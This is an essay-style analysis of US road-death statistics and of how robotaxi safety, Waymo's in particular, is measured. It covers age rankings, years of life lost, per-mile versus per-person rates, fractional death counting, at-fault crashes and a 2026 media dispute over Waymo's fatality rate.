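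Firearms' lead over crashes has since narrowed. For ages 0 to 19, *Racial and ethnic disparities in pediatric firearm deaths persist* gives rates per 100,000 of 5.7 for firearm deaths and 4.7 for crash deaths in 2022, and 5.5 and 4.9 in 2023. At ages 15 to 24, gun homicides and suicides together exceeded crash deaths by 1,538 in 2023 and by 933 in 2024. The gun-control group Everytown, in *Firearms are the leading cause of death for children and teens*, still ranked firearms first at ages 1 to 19 in 2024, based on provisional data. The order could reverse if the trend continues for a few more years, so anyone repeating the claim should give the year.

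### Which versions are still true

| Claim | Verdict on US data for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Leading cause at 8 to 34 (NICHD) | Out of date. At 25–34, overdoses killed nearly twice as many people as crashes, and suicide also killed more. |
| Leading cause at 5 to 45 (Templeton) | False for crashes. Close to true for all accidents combined. |
| Leading cause at 15 to 24 (NHTSA) | True if homicide and suicide are separate causes. Second if firearm deaths are pooled. |
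| No. 2 for children and young adults (Slotkin) | True for ages 1–24 with firearms pooled. Third at 1–34 on the same grouping. |

Slotkin's version holds up best. It is also true of children alone, but for a different reason. In 2024, cancer killed 1,124 children aged 1 to 14, and crashes killed 1,022.

The World Health Organization's claim about ages 5 to 29 covers the whole world, so American tables can't test it. Firearms are less likely to outrank crashes elsewhere; Faust calls their lead among the young "a uniquely American problem". An American writer who applies the global age range to the United States is making a different claim. The CDC compiles the American figures, and its page *About Transportation Safety* uses safer wording, calling crashes "a leading cause of death" without giving a rank.

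### A large share of few deaths

Even a correct ranking doesn't measure the risk of dying in a crash. Crashes account for a large share of deaths among young people mainly because young people rarely die of other causes. The table combines CDC's crash counts with the death rates in *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026).

| Age | Deaths from all causes per 100,000 | Crash deaths | Crashes as a share of all deaths | Crash deaths per 100,000 |
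|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 14.5 | 742 | 12.5% | 1.8 |
| 15–24 | 66.9 | 6,732 | 22.5% | 15.0 |
| 45–54 | 386.9 | 5,147 | 3.3% | 12.6 |
| 65 and over | 3,827 | 9,191 | 0.4% | 15.0 |

The last column is the share multiplied by the death rate from all causes. At 15 to 24, 22.5% of 66.9 is 15.0. At 65 and over, 0.4% of a much higher death rate is also 15.0. A person over 65 was as likely to die in a crash that year as someone aged 15 to 24, although crashes were more than fifty times as large a share of deaths in the younger group. Among children aged 5 to 14, one in eight deaths was in a crash, nearly four times the share at 45 to 54, but the children's risk of dying in a crash was about a seventh of the older group's.

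The road-death rates for young and old people are not exactly equal. NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash, and it recorded 8,019 deaths among people 65 and over in 2024, or 13.1 per 100,000. Its count is 13% below the death-certificate figure for this group but only 5% below it for all ages, perhaps because older people more often survive the first month and die later of their injuries. By either count, the young differ from the old much less than the shares suggest.

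The share of deaths caused by crashes can also rise while the risk of dying in one stays the same. Deaths from all causes at ages 15 to 24 fell from 29,953 in 2024 to 27,750 in 2025, according to provisional figures in *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026). If crashes had killed the same number of people that age in both years, their share would have risen from 22.5% to 24.3%.

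Wide age bands hide differences in risk as well as in rank. *Leading Mechanisms of Unintentional Injury Death Among Youth Ages 10–19 Years* (National Center for Health Statistics, 2026) gives a crash death rate of 2.0 per 100,000 at ages 10 to 14 and 12.0 at 15 to 19. This sixfold increase occurs at the ages when teenagers start to drive and to ride with friends who drive.

Drivers' risk of death per mile is high for teenagers, lowest in middle age, and high again for the very old, who are more fragile and so more likely to die in a given crash. The death rate per person shows less of this difference, because middle-aged people drive the most. Suppose two groups of drivers had death rates of 15.0 and 12.6 per 100,000 people, and those in the first group drove half as far. The first group's death rate per person would be only about 1.2 times the second's, but its death rate per mile would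 be about 2.4 times as high. Traffic counters can't record a driver's age, so researchers estimate each age group's miles from travel surveys, which makes these rates less precise than the national one.

### Years of life lost

Templeton's article takes account of age in another way, by counting the years victims would otherwise have lived rather than the number of deaths. The calculation subtracts each victim's age at death from a cut-off age, counts zero for anyone older than the cut-off, and adds up the results. Using a CDC tool with a cut-off of 80, he got 1.7 million years of life lost annually in American crashes. That moved crashes from seventh to third among the major causes of death, although he noted that suicide and accidental poisoning were close.

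The result depends heavily on the cut-off age. Someone who dies at 20 loses 60 years with a cut-off of 80 and 45 years with CDC's default of 65. Someone who dies at 70 loses ten years with the first cut-off and none with the second. In a comment under the article, Templeton recalled that the default reduced the years lost to crashes to about 1.2 million but brought crashes level with heart disease. He thought 65 was "too far off the real value", with good reason, since an American aged 65 in 2024 could expect to live another 19.7 years, according to Xu and colleagues.

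CDC's 2024 tables allow a rough recalculation, which treats everyone in an age band as dying at its midpoint:

| Cause, 2024 | Million years lost before 65 | Million years lost before 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | 0.9 | about 1.4 |
| Suicide | 0.9 | about 1.6 |
| Accidental poisoning | 1.5 | about 2.5 |
| Heart disease | 1.3 | more than 3.1 |
| Cancer | 1.5 | more than 3.7 |

The second column is less precise because CDC puts everyone over 65 in one band. The figure for crashes is between 1.36 and 1.50 million, depending on how many of the victims in that band were under 80. Templeton's 1.7 million is therefore too high for today. He put yearly deaths at about 40,000, close to the 41,241 on death certificates in 2024, so most of the drop comes from victims being older on average.

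NHTSA avoids a cut-off by counting the remaining life expectancy for each victim's age as years lost. Crashes ranked third by this method in 2004 and seventh in 2016. In 2016 they accounted for 1.42 million years lost, 3% of the total, compared with 9.4 million for cancer.

Counting years of life lost before 65 still makes crashes look much more important than counting deaths does. Heart disease killed about 17 times as many people as crashes in 2024 but accounted for only about one and a half times as many years lost before 65. Templeton concluded that work on robocars was "even more vital than we might have thought", which follows only if years lost are the right thing to count.

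Many people would object to counting years of life lost instead of deaths. With a cut-off of 80, preventing one death at 20 counts as much as preventing six at 70, and saving an 85-year-old counts for nothing. This conflicts with the view that each person has an equal claim to be kept alive, and using life expectancy instead of a cut-off reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Defenders of the weighting reply that someone who dies at 20 has missed most of a life that the 85-year-old has had, which philosophers call the "fair innings" argument. Death statistics can't settle this disagreement, but a writer should be consistent, and not count years when comparing crashes with cancer and then switch to lives when that suits a different comparison.

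### One year and a whole lifetime

All the figures so far are for 2024. They compare people who were 20 that year with different people who were 70, and don't follow anyone through life. Crashes cause nearly a quarter of deaths at ages 15 to 24, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of today's teenagers will die on the road. Nearly all of them will survive to 25, and most will eventually die of something else.

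Multiplying the yearly death rate by life expectancy gives a rough lifetime risk. NHTSA's rate for 2024 was 11.54 deaths per 100,000 people and life expectancy was 79.0 years, which gives about 912 per 100,000, or one person in 110. For someone aged 15 to 24, the chance of dying in a crash was about 1 in 6,650 in 2024, or roughly 1 in 665 over the ten years from 15 to 24.

The lifetime figure holds only if the road-death rate stays at its 2024 level for 79 years. At the 2025 rate of 10.7 deaths per 100,000 people, it becomes one in 118. An advocate who quotes a lifetime risk for a child born today is assuming that nothing will make driving safer, even though advocates expect self-driving cars to do so.

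### What age adds to the case for automation

Age strengthens the argument in some ways. Preventing a road death saves more years of life, on average, than preventing a death from heart disease. Some young drivers' crashes also involve failures, such as drunk driving, that a car without a human driver can't have. NHTSA reports that 28% of drivers aged 21 to 24 in fatal crashes in 2024 were over the 0.08 blood-alcohol limit, compared with 7% of those aged 75 or over.

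A rank among causes of death doesn't show how many of the victims were in a car that automation might replace. Of the 1,032 children under 15 who died on American roads in 2024, 677 were in passenger vehicles and 106 were in or on other kinds of vehicle. The remaining 249, nearly a quarter, were outside any vehicle, mostly walking or cycling. Among teenagers, 2,376 of the 3,058 road deaths in 2021 were in passenger vehicles, according to the Insurance Institute. At ages 16 to 19, 62% of those who died in such vehicles were driving.

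A teenager who takes a robotaxi home from a party instead of driving benefits from automation on the first trip. But a child crossing the road benefits only if the approaching car is automated, so the benefit to children on foot would depend on how many other people had given up driving, however the children's own families travel. Slotkin's essay cites 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians for Waymo than for human drivers, which is encouraging, but that figure covers pedestrians of all ages.

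Simpler measures could save some of the same lives. In NHTSA's 2024 data, 57% of the 15- to 20-year-olds who died in passenger vehicles, and whose seat belt use was known, were not wearing one. Faust attributes the long fall in children's crash deaths to airbags, better belts, child seats and safer roads, and is probably right.

Slotkin hopes that Waymo's results put the country on a path to "eliminating traffic deaths as a leading cause of mortality". The crash death rate at each age would be a better measure of progress than the rank, which also depends on how many people die of other causes. Faust found that by 2024–25 cancer had become the leading cause of death at ages 5 to 17 in four states, although cancer death rates among children there had fallen or stayed flat. Cancer rose in the ranking because fewer children were dying in crashes.

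## Choosing between deaths per person and deaths per mile

A simple identity links deaths per person to deaths per mile:

deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles per person

With the 2025 figures from NHTSA and the U.S. Census Bureau, 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles times 9,724 vehicle miles per person gives 10.7 deaths per 100,000 people. The mileage per person includes miles driven by trucks and buses, so it isn't how far a typical resident drives.

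The table applies the identity to other years, using *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), a yearly summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The last row is for Great Britain and uses rounded official figures of 1,600 deaths, 335 billion vehicle miles and 67 million people.

| | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Vehicle miles per person | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
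| US, 2019 | 1.11 | 9,930 | 11.1 |
| US, 2020 | 1.34 | 8,810 | 11.8 |
| US, 2021 | 1.38 | 9,460 | 13.0 |
| US, 2024 | 1.19 | 9,690 | 11.5 |
| Great Britain, 2024 | about 0.48 | about 5,000 | about 2.4 |

In 2024, an American was nearly five times as likely as a Briton to die on the road, but the American death rate per mile was only two and a half times the British one. The rest of the gap exists because American vehicles cover almost twice as many miles per resident. If Americans had driven as little as Britons, at the same American risk per mile, their death rate would have been about 6 per 100,000 people.

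In the first two years of the pandemic, deaths per mile rose almost entirely in 2020, while deaths per person rose more in 2021. In 2020, deaths per mile rose by 21%, but deaths per person rose by only 7% because miles driven per person fell by 11%. In 2021, deaths per mile rose by just 2.5%, but deaths per person rose by 10% because people went back to driving. The two measures moved in opposite directions in the second quarter of 2020. Deaths fell by 0.3% from a year earlier, but the rate per mile jumped from 1.09 to 1.43 because traffic had dropped by about a quarter.

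IIHS calculates that deaths per mile fell 64% from 1975 to 2024, while deaths per person fell only 44%. Deaths per person fell less because vehicles covered 57% more miles per resident in 2024 than in 1975. If miles per resident had stayed at the 1975 level, the 2024 rate per mile would have meant 7.3 deaths per 100,000 people instead of 11.5.

### A safer driver or a safer society

The rate per mile is the right measure for comparing how safe two drivers are over the same distance. A rate per person would make any small fleet look safe. If robotaxis drove 100 million miles a year in a region of five million people and killed at ten times the national rate per mile, they would cause about 11 deaths a year. That is 0.2 per 100,000 residents, far below the national rate of 10.7.

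Companies and most crash researchers divide by miles. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and Teoh and colleagues also use vehicle miles. The best argument for dividing by miles is that it isolates what the driver controls. Software can brake earlier or leave more room, but it can't change how many people live in Phoenix or how far they need to travel.

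Deaths per person is the better measure of whether a society has become safer. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives an extreme case. In 1900, Americans owned 8,000 motor vehicles and drove them 100 million miles, and 36 people died. The death rate per mile was about 30 times that of 2024. But hardly any of the country's some 76 million residents drove, so the average person's risk of being killed was only about one in two million.

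Advocates of public transport and of Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries, often prefer rates per person or city totals. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* judges Waymo by whether casualties have fallen in the cities it serves. It quotes David Zipper, a transport journalist, who argues that "we shouldn't be asking only" whether robotaxis are safer per mile, because they might lead people to travel more by car or give up transit.

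Deaths per mile can fall while deaths per person rise. A city with 100 deaths over 10 billion miles of driving has a rate of 1.0 per 100 million miles. If its residents start driving another 5 billion miles on a safe new highway, at half that rate, 25 more people die. The city's rate per mile improves to 0.83, but its death toll rises by a quarter. A city that moves commuters from cars to trains could have fewer deaths with no improvement per mile. Similarly, a 20% cut in deaths per mile leaves deaths per person unchanged if miles per person rise by 25%, though how much extra travel automation would cause is a separate question.

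A rate per person also has a weakness, because it can fall when people travel less, even if that leaves them worse off. For example, deaths per person would fall if a recession left people unable to afford petrol.

Phoenix's death totals, like San Francisco's, are a poor test of a small fleet's safety. Streetsblog points out that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023, although Waymo has operated there since 2020. In 2023 Waymo's driverless cars covered 6.5 million miles in the city, according to figures in Teoh and colleagues. Human drivers covered about 24 billion miles in the urban area, not counting freeways. Waymo's share was less than 0.03%, so even a perfect fleet could not have noticeably changed the total. Pedestrian deaths also rose by 17% nationally over the same years.

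People who cite deaths per person and people who cite deaths per mile are mostly answering different questions. "Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers" is a claim about driving, so the right measure is a rate per mile. Whether "robotaxis will make Americans safer" also depends on how many miles Americans travel, because that claim is about a population.

### Trips, hours and passengers

Deaths can also be counted per trip or per hour of travel. Deaths per trip are useful for comparing ways of making the same journey, especially when the routes differ in length. To compare fast and slow travel, deaths per hour can be a better measure. If walking at 3 mph and driving at 30 mph were equally dangerous per hour, walking would be ten times as dangerous per mile.

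Some official tables give deaths per registered vehicle. According to the National Safety Council, between 2015 and 2024 American road deaths rose by 13%, deaths per mile by 7%, and deaths per registered vehicle by only 1%. A campaigner could truthfully quote any of the three. Comparing deaths per registered vehicle would be especially unfair to robotaxis, because they drive for much of the day while most private cars sit parked.

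Passenger miles count the distance that people travel, so a bus carrying 30 people for a mile adds 30 passenger miles. Suppose that buses were involved in five times as many deaths per vehicle mile as cars, and that the average bus carried 30 people and the average car 1.5. Per passenger mile, buses would have a quarter of the death rate of cars. Streetsblog writes that public transport is "95 percent safer than vehicles" without saying what measure it uses, but passenger miles would be the natural choice.

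Robotaxis compare less favorably with private cars per passenger mile than per vehicle mile, because they drive some miles empty. If a robotaxi drives two miles to collect one rider and then three miles with the rider inside, it covers five vehicle miles but only three passenger miles. Someone driving alone would have covered three of each. The robotaxi would therefore need a crash rate 40% lower per vehicle mile to match the private car per passenger mile. Waymo's reported reductions are much larger than that, but a fleet that was only slightly better than human drivers per vehicle mile could be worse per passenger mile.

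One could also count only occupied miles, leaving out the distance robotaxis drive with nobody inside. Researchers can't yet do this because, as Teoh and colleagues note, neither Waymo's mileage nor human drivers' mileage is split by whether the car had a passenger.

### Crashes with nobody in the car

Empty cars affect the number of injuries as well as the number of miles. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough that someone would or might have called the police, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31, 25 (81%) caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 (55%) in which the Waymo had an occupant. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from cars being empty rather than from better driving.

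If the crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as those of occupied ones, there would have been roughly 29 crashes with a known or possible injury instead of 21. Waymo's rate of such crashes would then have been about 66% below the human rate, rather than 75%. This assumes that empty and occupied cars have similar crashes, but they may not, because cars with riders may be on different streets at different times.

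Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. Empty cars distort a measure of how well the software drives. If the aim is to count casualties, having nobody inside is a real benefit when a robotaxi replaces an ordinary taxi, whose driver is at risk even between fares. The benefit is less clear when a robotaxi replaces a private car, because the owner would not have made the empty part of the journey.

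Waymo has a good reply to the suggestion that empty cars explain its results. Airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so the number of crashes that set off an airbag doesn't depend on occupancy. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, 82% fewer with any injury, and 95% fewer with an airbag deployment in the Waymo itself.

The reductions in injuries and airbag deployments are both 82% partly by coincidence. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are thought to go unreported to the police, but it doesn't adjust the human airbag rate. Without the adjustment, the injury reduction would be about 74%. This strengthens the reply, because if empty cars explained most of the result, the reduction should be larger for injuries than for airbag deployments.

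The airbag comparison still doesn't give the exact effect of occupancy, because many minor injuries happen in impacts too gentle to set off an airbag. It is also a poor measure of harm to people outside cars, since a car can kill a pedestrian without its airbags deploying. Motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles made up 38% of American road deaths in 2024, according to NHTSA. For these victims, however, it hardly matters whether the car was empty, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 86% fewer with injured cyclists and 82% fewer with injured motorcyclists. Together with the airbag figures, this makes it very unlikely that empty seats account for most of Waymo's advantage, although none of these figures is a death rate.

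### When a company publishes no mileage

All of this depends on Waymo's decision to publish its mileage. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 that Teoh and colleagues judged definitely or possibly worth reporting to the police. Waymo had 64. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from those numbers which company's cars were safer.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that the Insurance Institute wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its miles, and that Waymo supports stronger reporting rules. Teoh and colleagues ask for mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles reported separately. Without that separation, a company could make its driverless crash rate look lower by including miles driven under a human's supervision.

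Until that happens, researchers can still compare a fleet's mix of crash types with that of human drivers, which requires no mileage data. For example, left turns across traffic might account for 20% of human crashes but only 10% of a fleet's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applies this method to every company that reports under the federal Standing General Order.

Jang reduced the federal files to 2,450 separate incidents, of which 828 fell in 2021–2024, the years covered by an available national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers. Jang used a large language model to classify each incident from the company's description, using the crash types in the human-driver data. To leave out minor scrapes, Jang applied two alternative filters, one keeping only crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and the other keeping only those that a reasonable person would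 report. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both filters.

Two differences passed. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. Waymo's mileage-based figures are consistent with this. Its cars had no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, while human drivers would have had about 54 over the same distance.

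Other differences disappeared on inspection. Reversing crashes at first seemed to make up ten times as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human-driven ones, but only because companies often tow their own cars after minor damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the sample.

### Using other people's mistakes to measure distance

Jang also used quasi-induced exposure, which treats the crashes a driver didn't cause as a rough stand-in for distance. The more a car is on the road, the more often other drivers run into the back of it. Dividing the number of times the car rear-ends somebody else by the number of times it is rear-ended therefore gives a measure of its own driving. For all human drivers together the ratio is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind.

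For driverless cars, the ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they hit the car in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind.

The method fails if a car's behaviour changes how often others hit it. A robotaxi that brakes abruptly would be rear-ended more often, which would make it seem to have driven further and so lower its ratio. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact. Waymo's published mileage allows a more direct check. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's cars hit another car twice and were hit by other cars 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, other cars hit them 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though with so few crashes the difference could be chance. If it is real, the method underestimates Waymo's mileage and makes its driving look somewhat worse than it is.

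The study provides less evidence about the companies that keep their mileage private. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless incidents under the broader of Jang's two definitions, and for all but one under the narrower. Without Waymo, the rear-end ratio is 0.143, but the confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.45. The crash descriptions also come from the companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the company's account. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end analysis. The finding on turns across traffic is less secure because it relies on the model's classifications, which no field in the federal files could confirm.

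As Jang acknowledges, shares can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers. A fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same shares as human drivers, so you would need its mileage to see the difference.

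## Counting deaths, crashes and vehicles in the same way

Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. The crash rate is one per 200 miles, but the crash damaged two vehicles, so the rate of crashed vehicles is one per 100 miles. Waymo uses this example to explain why it counts vehicles when it compares its fleet with human drivers.

Now suppose one of the cars is a robotaxi. Its operator knows that the robotaxi drove 100 miles and had a crash, but has no record of the other car's 100 miles. If the operator compared the robotaxi's one crash per 100 miles with the rate of one crash per 200 miles for all traffic, the robotaxi would look twice as dangerous as the average car, even though each car had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing it with the rate of one crashed vehicle per 100 miles correctly shows no difference.

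In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, or about 1.8 vehicles per crash. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that comes to 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A small fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would be in 3.3 crashes per million miles, and comparing that with 1.9 would make it seem to crash nearly 80% more often. The mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually give the number of crashes but not the number of vehicles in them.

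Teoh and colleagues count vehicles for both Waymo and human drivers. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles that someone would or might have reported to the police, 68% lower than the 4.06 crashed vehicles per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. If the researchers had counted human crashes instead, at 1.8 vehicles per crash, the human rate would have been about 2.3, and Waymo's rate would have been about 43% lower.

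Both sets of figures also need the same rule for which vehicles count as involved in a crash. Police data leave out any vehicle that nothing touched and treat a parked car as a fixed object. Waymo applies both rules to its fleet. This makes the comparison fair, but both sets of figures leave out some harm. If a car brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide without touching it, neither set counts the car that braked.

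### Crashes per mile and miles per crash

Companies and journalists often report miles driven per crash instead of crashes per mile. The two measures contain the same information, but differences in crash rates are harder to judge from miles per crash. Waymo quotes an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of guidelines for research on automated vehicles' crash rates. One automated system drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for human drivers. Another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for human drivers. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than the humans, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

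Miles per crash also can't be calculated for a fleet that has had no crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a Level 4 car of any company between July 2021 and December 2024. Waymo's rate for that period was zero deaths per mile, but its miles per death were undefined.

### Zipper and Piper on Waymo's deaths

A dispute in January 2026 involved both an upside-down rate (miles per death instead of deaths per mile) and a mismatch between deaths and vehicles. In the Bloomberg article *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reported a calculation he credited to Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, with one death in each. Zipper presented the resulting rate, one death per 63.5 million miles, as worse than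 that of the average American driver.

Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. According to Piper, Zipper had written that Americans drive 123 million miles per death, which would make Waymo's death rate almost twice the human one. But his source gave 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 79 million miles per death. Piper suspected that he "took the wrong reciprocal", but the exact mistake is unclear, because moving the decimal point in 1.26 would give 126 million, not 123 million.

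Bloomberg corrected the figure on 20 January, and the article now says that Americans drive around 80 million miles per death. With that figure, Waymo's rate is about 25% higher than the human rate instead of nearly double. Piper also made a correction, because an earlier version of her article gave 1.26 deaths per 100,000 miles, which is a thousand times too high.

Bloomberg's correction did not fix the second problem. The figure of 80 million miles per death is the total miles driven by every vehicle in the country, divided by all road deaths. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, both cars' miles count towards that one death. Waymo's figure of 63.5 million includes only Waymo's miles but counts each death in full, even though both crashes also involved other vehicles. Comparing the two figures is the same mistake as comparing the robotaxi's one crash per 100 miles with one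 crash per 200 miles for all traffic.

Piper therefore calculated that human drivers travel 56 million miles for each vehicle involved in a fatal crash. She doesn't show her working, but the figure is plausible. There were 1.08 deaths per fatal crash in 2024, so 79 million miles per death is about 86 million miles per fatal crash. Her figure then implies about 1.5 vehicles per fatal crash. That is fewer than the 1.8 for crashes in general, which makes sense because many fatal crashes involve a single car that leaves the road or hits a pedestrian.

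Measured this way, Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes about 12% less often per mile than human-driven ones. The counts in Teoh and colleagues' paper, which cover city streets but not freeways, show one human-driven vehicle in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles. That makes the gap in Waymo's favour larger. Piper puts little weight on the deaths, because there are so few, and relies on Waymo's much lower rates of serious injuries and airbag deployments.

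She is also right that Zipper drew too broad a conclusion. After discussing how little can be learned from the deaths, he wrote that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis crash more or less often than people driving the same trips. That doesn't follow, because crashes of all kinds are far more common than deaths, and Waymo has had plenty to count. If he had limited the claim to deaths, Piper would have agreed with him. His article also argues that other safety measures would be more cost-effective, and that argument doesn't depend on this arithmetic.

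Zipper made a better point when he complained that Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's reason is that counting serious injuries alone would make a technology look safer if it turned serious injuries into deaths. But the combined category can also hide a difference between the two. Up to June 2026, Waymo reported 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55. Those numbers imply three such crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. By Waymo's definition, the two fatal crashes should be among the three. The 95% reduction therefore comes almost entirely from injuries that people survived, and is weak evidence about deaths.

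### Sharing a death among the vehicles

Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another way to make the two sides of the comparison match. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. One of Waymo's fatal crashes involved three vehicles and the other seven, so Waymo's share was a third of one death and a seventh of the other. These add up to 0.48, but Koopman gives 0.47 because he rounds each share first.

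The shares from any one crash add up to the number of people who died in it, so the shares for every vehicle in the country add up to the national death total. A fleet's fractional deaths per mile can therefore be compared directly with the usual national rate. The table shows how this works in the two-car example if one person dies.

| Rate per 100 miles | All traffic (two cars, 200 miles) | Small fleet (one of the cars, 100 miles) |
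|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Crashed vehicles | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths, counted in full | 0.5 | 1 |
| Deaths, shared among the vehicles | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only counting crashed vehicles or shared deaths gives the fleet the same rate as the rest of the traffic. Counting deaths in full also makes the rate fall as a fleet grows, even if its cars become no safer. If both cars in the example belonged to the fleet, it would have one death in 200 miles instead of one in 100. Waymo gives this as one reason for not using deaths or injured people per mile. It also points out that the federal crash reports record only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt.

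At 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, 127 million miles of average driving would lead to 1.6 deaths. Waymo's share, 0.48 deaths, is 70% below that, although counting vehicles in fatal crashes put Waymo only 12% below human drivers. The results differ, despite coming from the same two crashes, because each vehicle's share of a death is smaller when more vehicles are involved. Waymo's crashes involved three and seven vehicles, while the average fatal crash involves about 1.5. If a Waymo had hit and killed a pedestrian with no other vehicle involved, that crash alone would have added a whole death, about twice as much as the other two crashes together.

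Waymo objects to fractional counting for this reason, even though it makes Waymo's record on deaths look better than Waymo's own method does. I think the objection is sound for judging how often a fleet gets into fatal crashes, but Koopman's method is right for anyone using ordinary deaths per mile.

Koopman judged Waymo's record to be roughly comparable to a human driver's, with far too little data for confidence. He assumed that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and he compared Waymo's total of 0.47 with 0.63. But 0.63 is the probability that an average driver would have at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles. The expected number is 1, because some drivers would have two or more. On his assumption, Waymo's total was therefore less than half the human one.

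### Whether to count only at-fault crashes

Some of Waymo's supporters want to count only the crashes that its cars caused. It seems unfair to count a death against a company whose car was standing still when a speeding driver hit it. If human drivers cause most of the crashes that robotaxis are in, many of those crashes should disappear as robotaxis replace the humans. The cars' sensors also record far more evidence about who was to blame than investigators usually have.

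Insurance claims already depend largely on who was at fault. Waymo cites a study of about 25 million driverless miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The study followed earlier work led by the insurer Swiss Re.

Koopman opposes using at-fault crashes as the main measure. He imagines a robotaxi that brakes so sharply that other drivers keep running into it. It might never be legally to blame, but if it crashed twice as often as a human driver, its passengers would be in more danger. Counting only at-fault crashes would also give companies less reason to make their cars good at avoiding other people's mistakes. A human driver who sees a car about to run a red light and waits for it to pass gets no credit in an at-fault count, because the crash would have been the other driver's fault.

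Blame is also often divided. Koopman describes a robotaxi that turned in front of a speeding oncoming car. The crash injured one person in each vehicle, and the company said the other driver was mostly at fault. The speeding may well have been the worse offence, but the robotaxi still made a dangerous turn.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. Zipper recounts that the robotaxi then rolled another 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian trapped underneath. The robotaxi didn't cause the first impact, but a rule that assigned the whole crash to the human driver would leave out what the robotaxi did afterwards.

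Another difficulty is deciding who should assign blame. Companies hold most of the evidence and write the crash reports, and Koopman doesn't trust them to judge their own cars. A court might take years to reach a decision, and a company can avoid one by settling. He recommends publishing an at-fault rate alongside the rate for all crashes, once there is an independent and transparent way to assign blame. I think that's right, because comparing the two rates would show whether a fleet was avoiding crashes in general or only those it would be blamed for. Waymo's own safety figures include every crash regardless of fault, which the company regards as a legal question.

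Anyone who counts only at-fault crashes for self-driving cars has to do the same for human drivers. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that were serious enough to report, Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in five and might have been in another five. Ten crashes in 50 million miles is 0.2 per million. That is 95% lower than the human rate of 4.06, but the human rate includes drivers who weren't at fault, such as those hit while stopped at a red light. If each human crash had one driver mainly to blame, the human at-fault rate would be about 2.3 per million miles and the reduction about 91%. This is a rough estimate, and it relies on the companies' own descriptions of their crashes.

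### Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars

Federal reports and news coverage show three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars up to August 2026. All three cars were empty.

| Date and place | What happened | Vehicles | Waymo's share of the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, San Francisco | A speeding SUV hit a queue of traffic in which the Waymo had stopped | 7 | 0.14 |
| 14 September 2025, Tempe, Arizona | A motorcyclist hit the back of the Waymo, fell, and was struck by another car | 3 | 0.33 |
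| 7 August 2026, Dallas | An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the Waymo | 2 | 0.50 |

Platform Aeronaut republishes Waymo's federal report on the San Francisco crash as *Report 30270-9724*. The SUV hit the car behind the Waymo and pushed it into the Waymo, which spun and struck a fourth vehicle. One person and an animal died at the scene. The report accounts for at least six vehicles, while Koopman counts seven. If there were six, Waymo's share would be 0.17 instead of 0.14.

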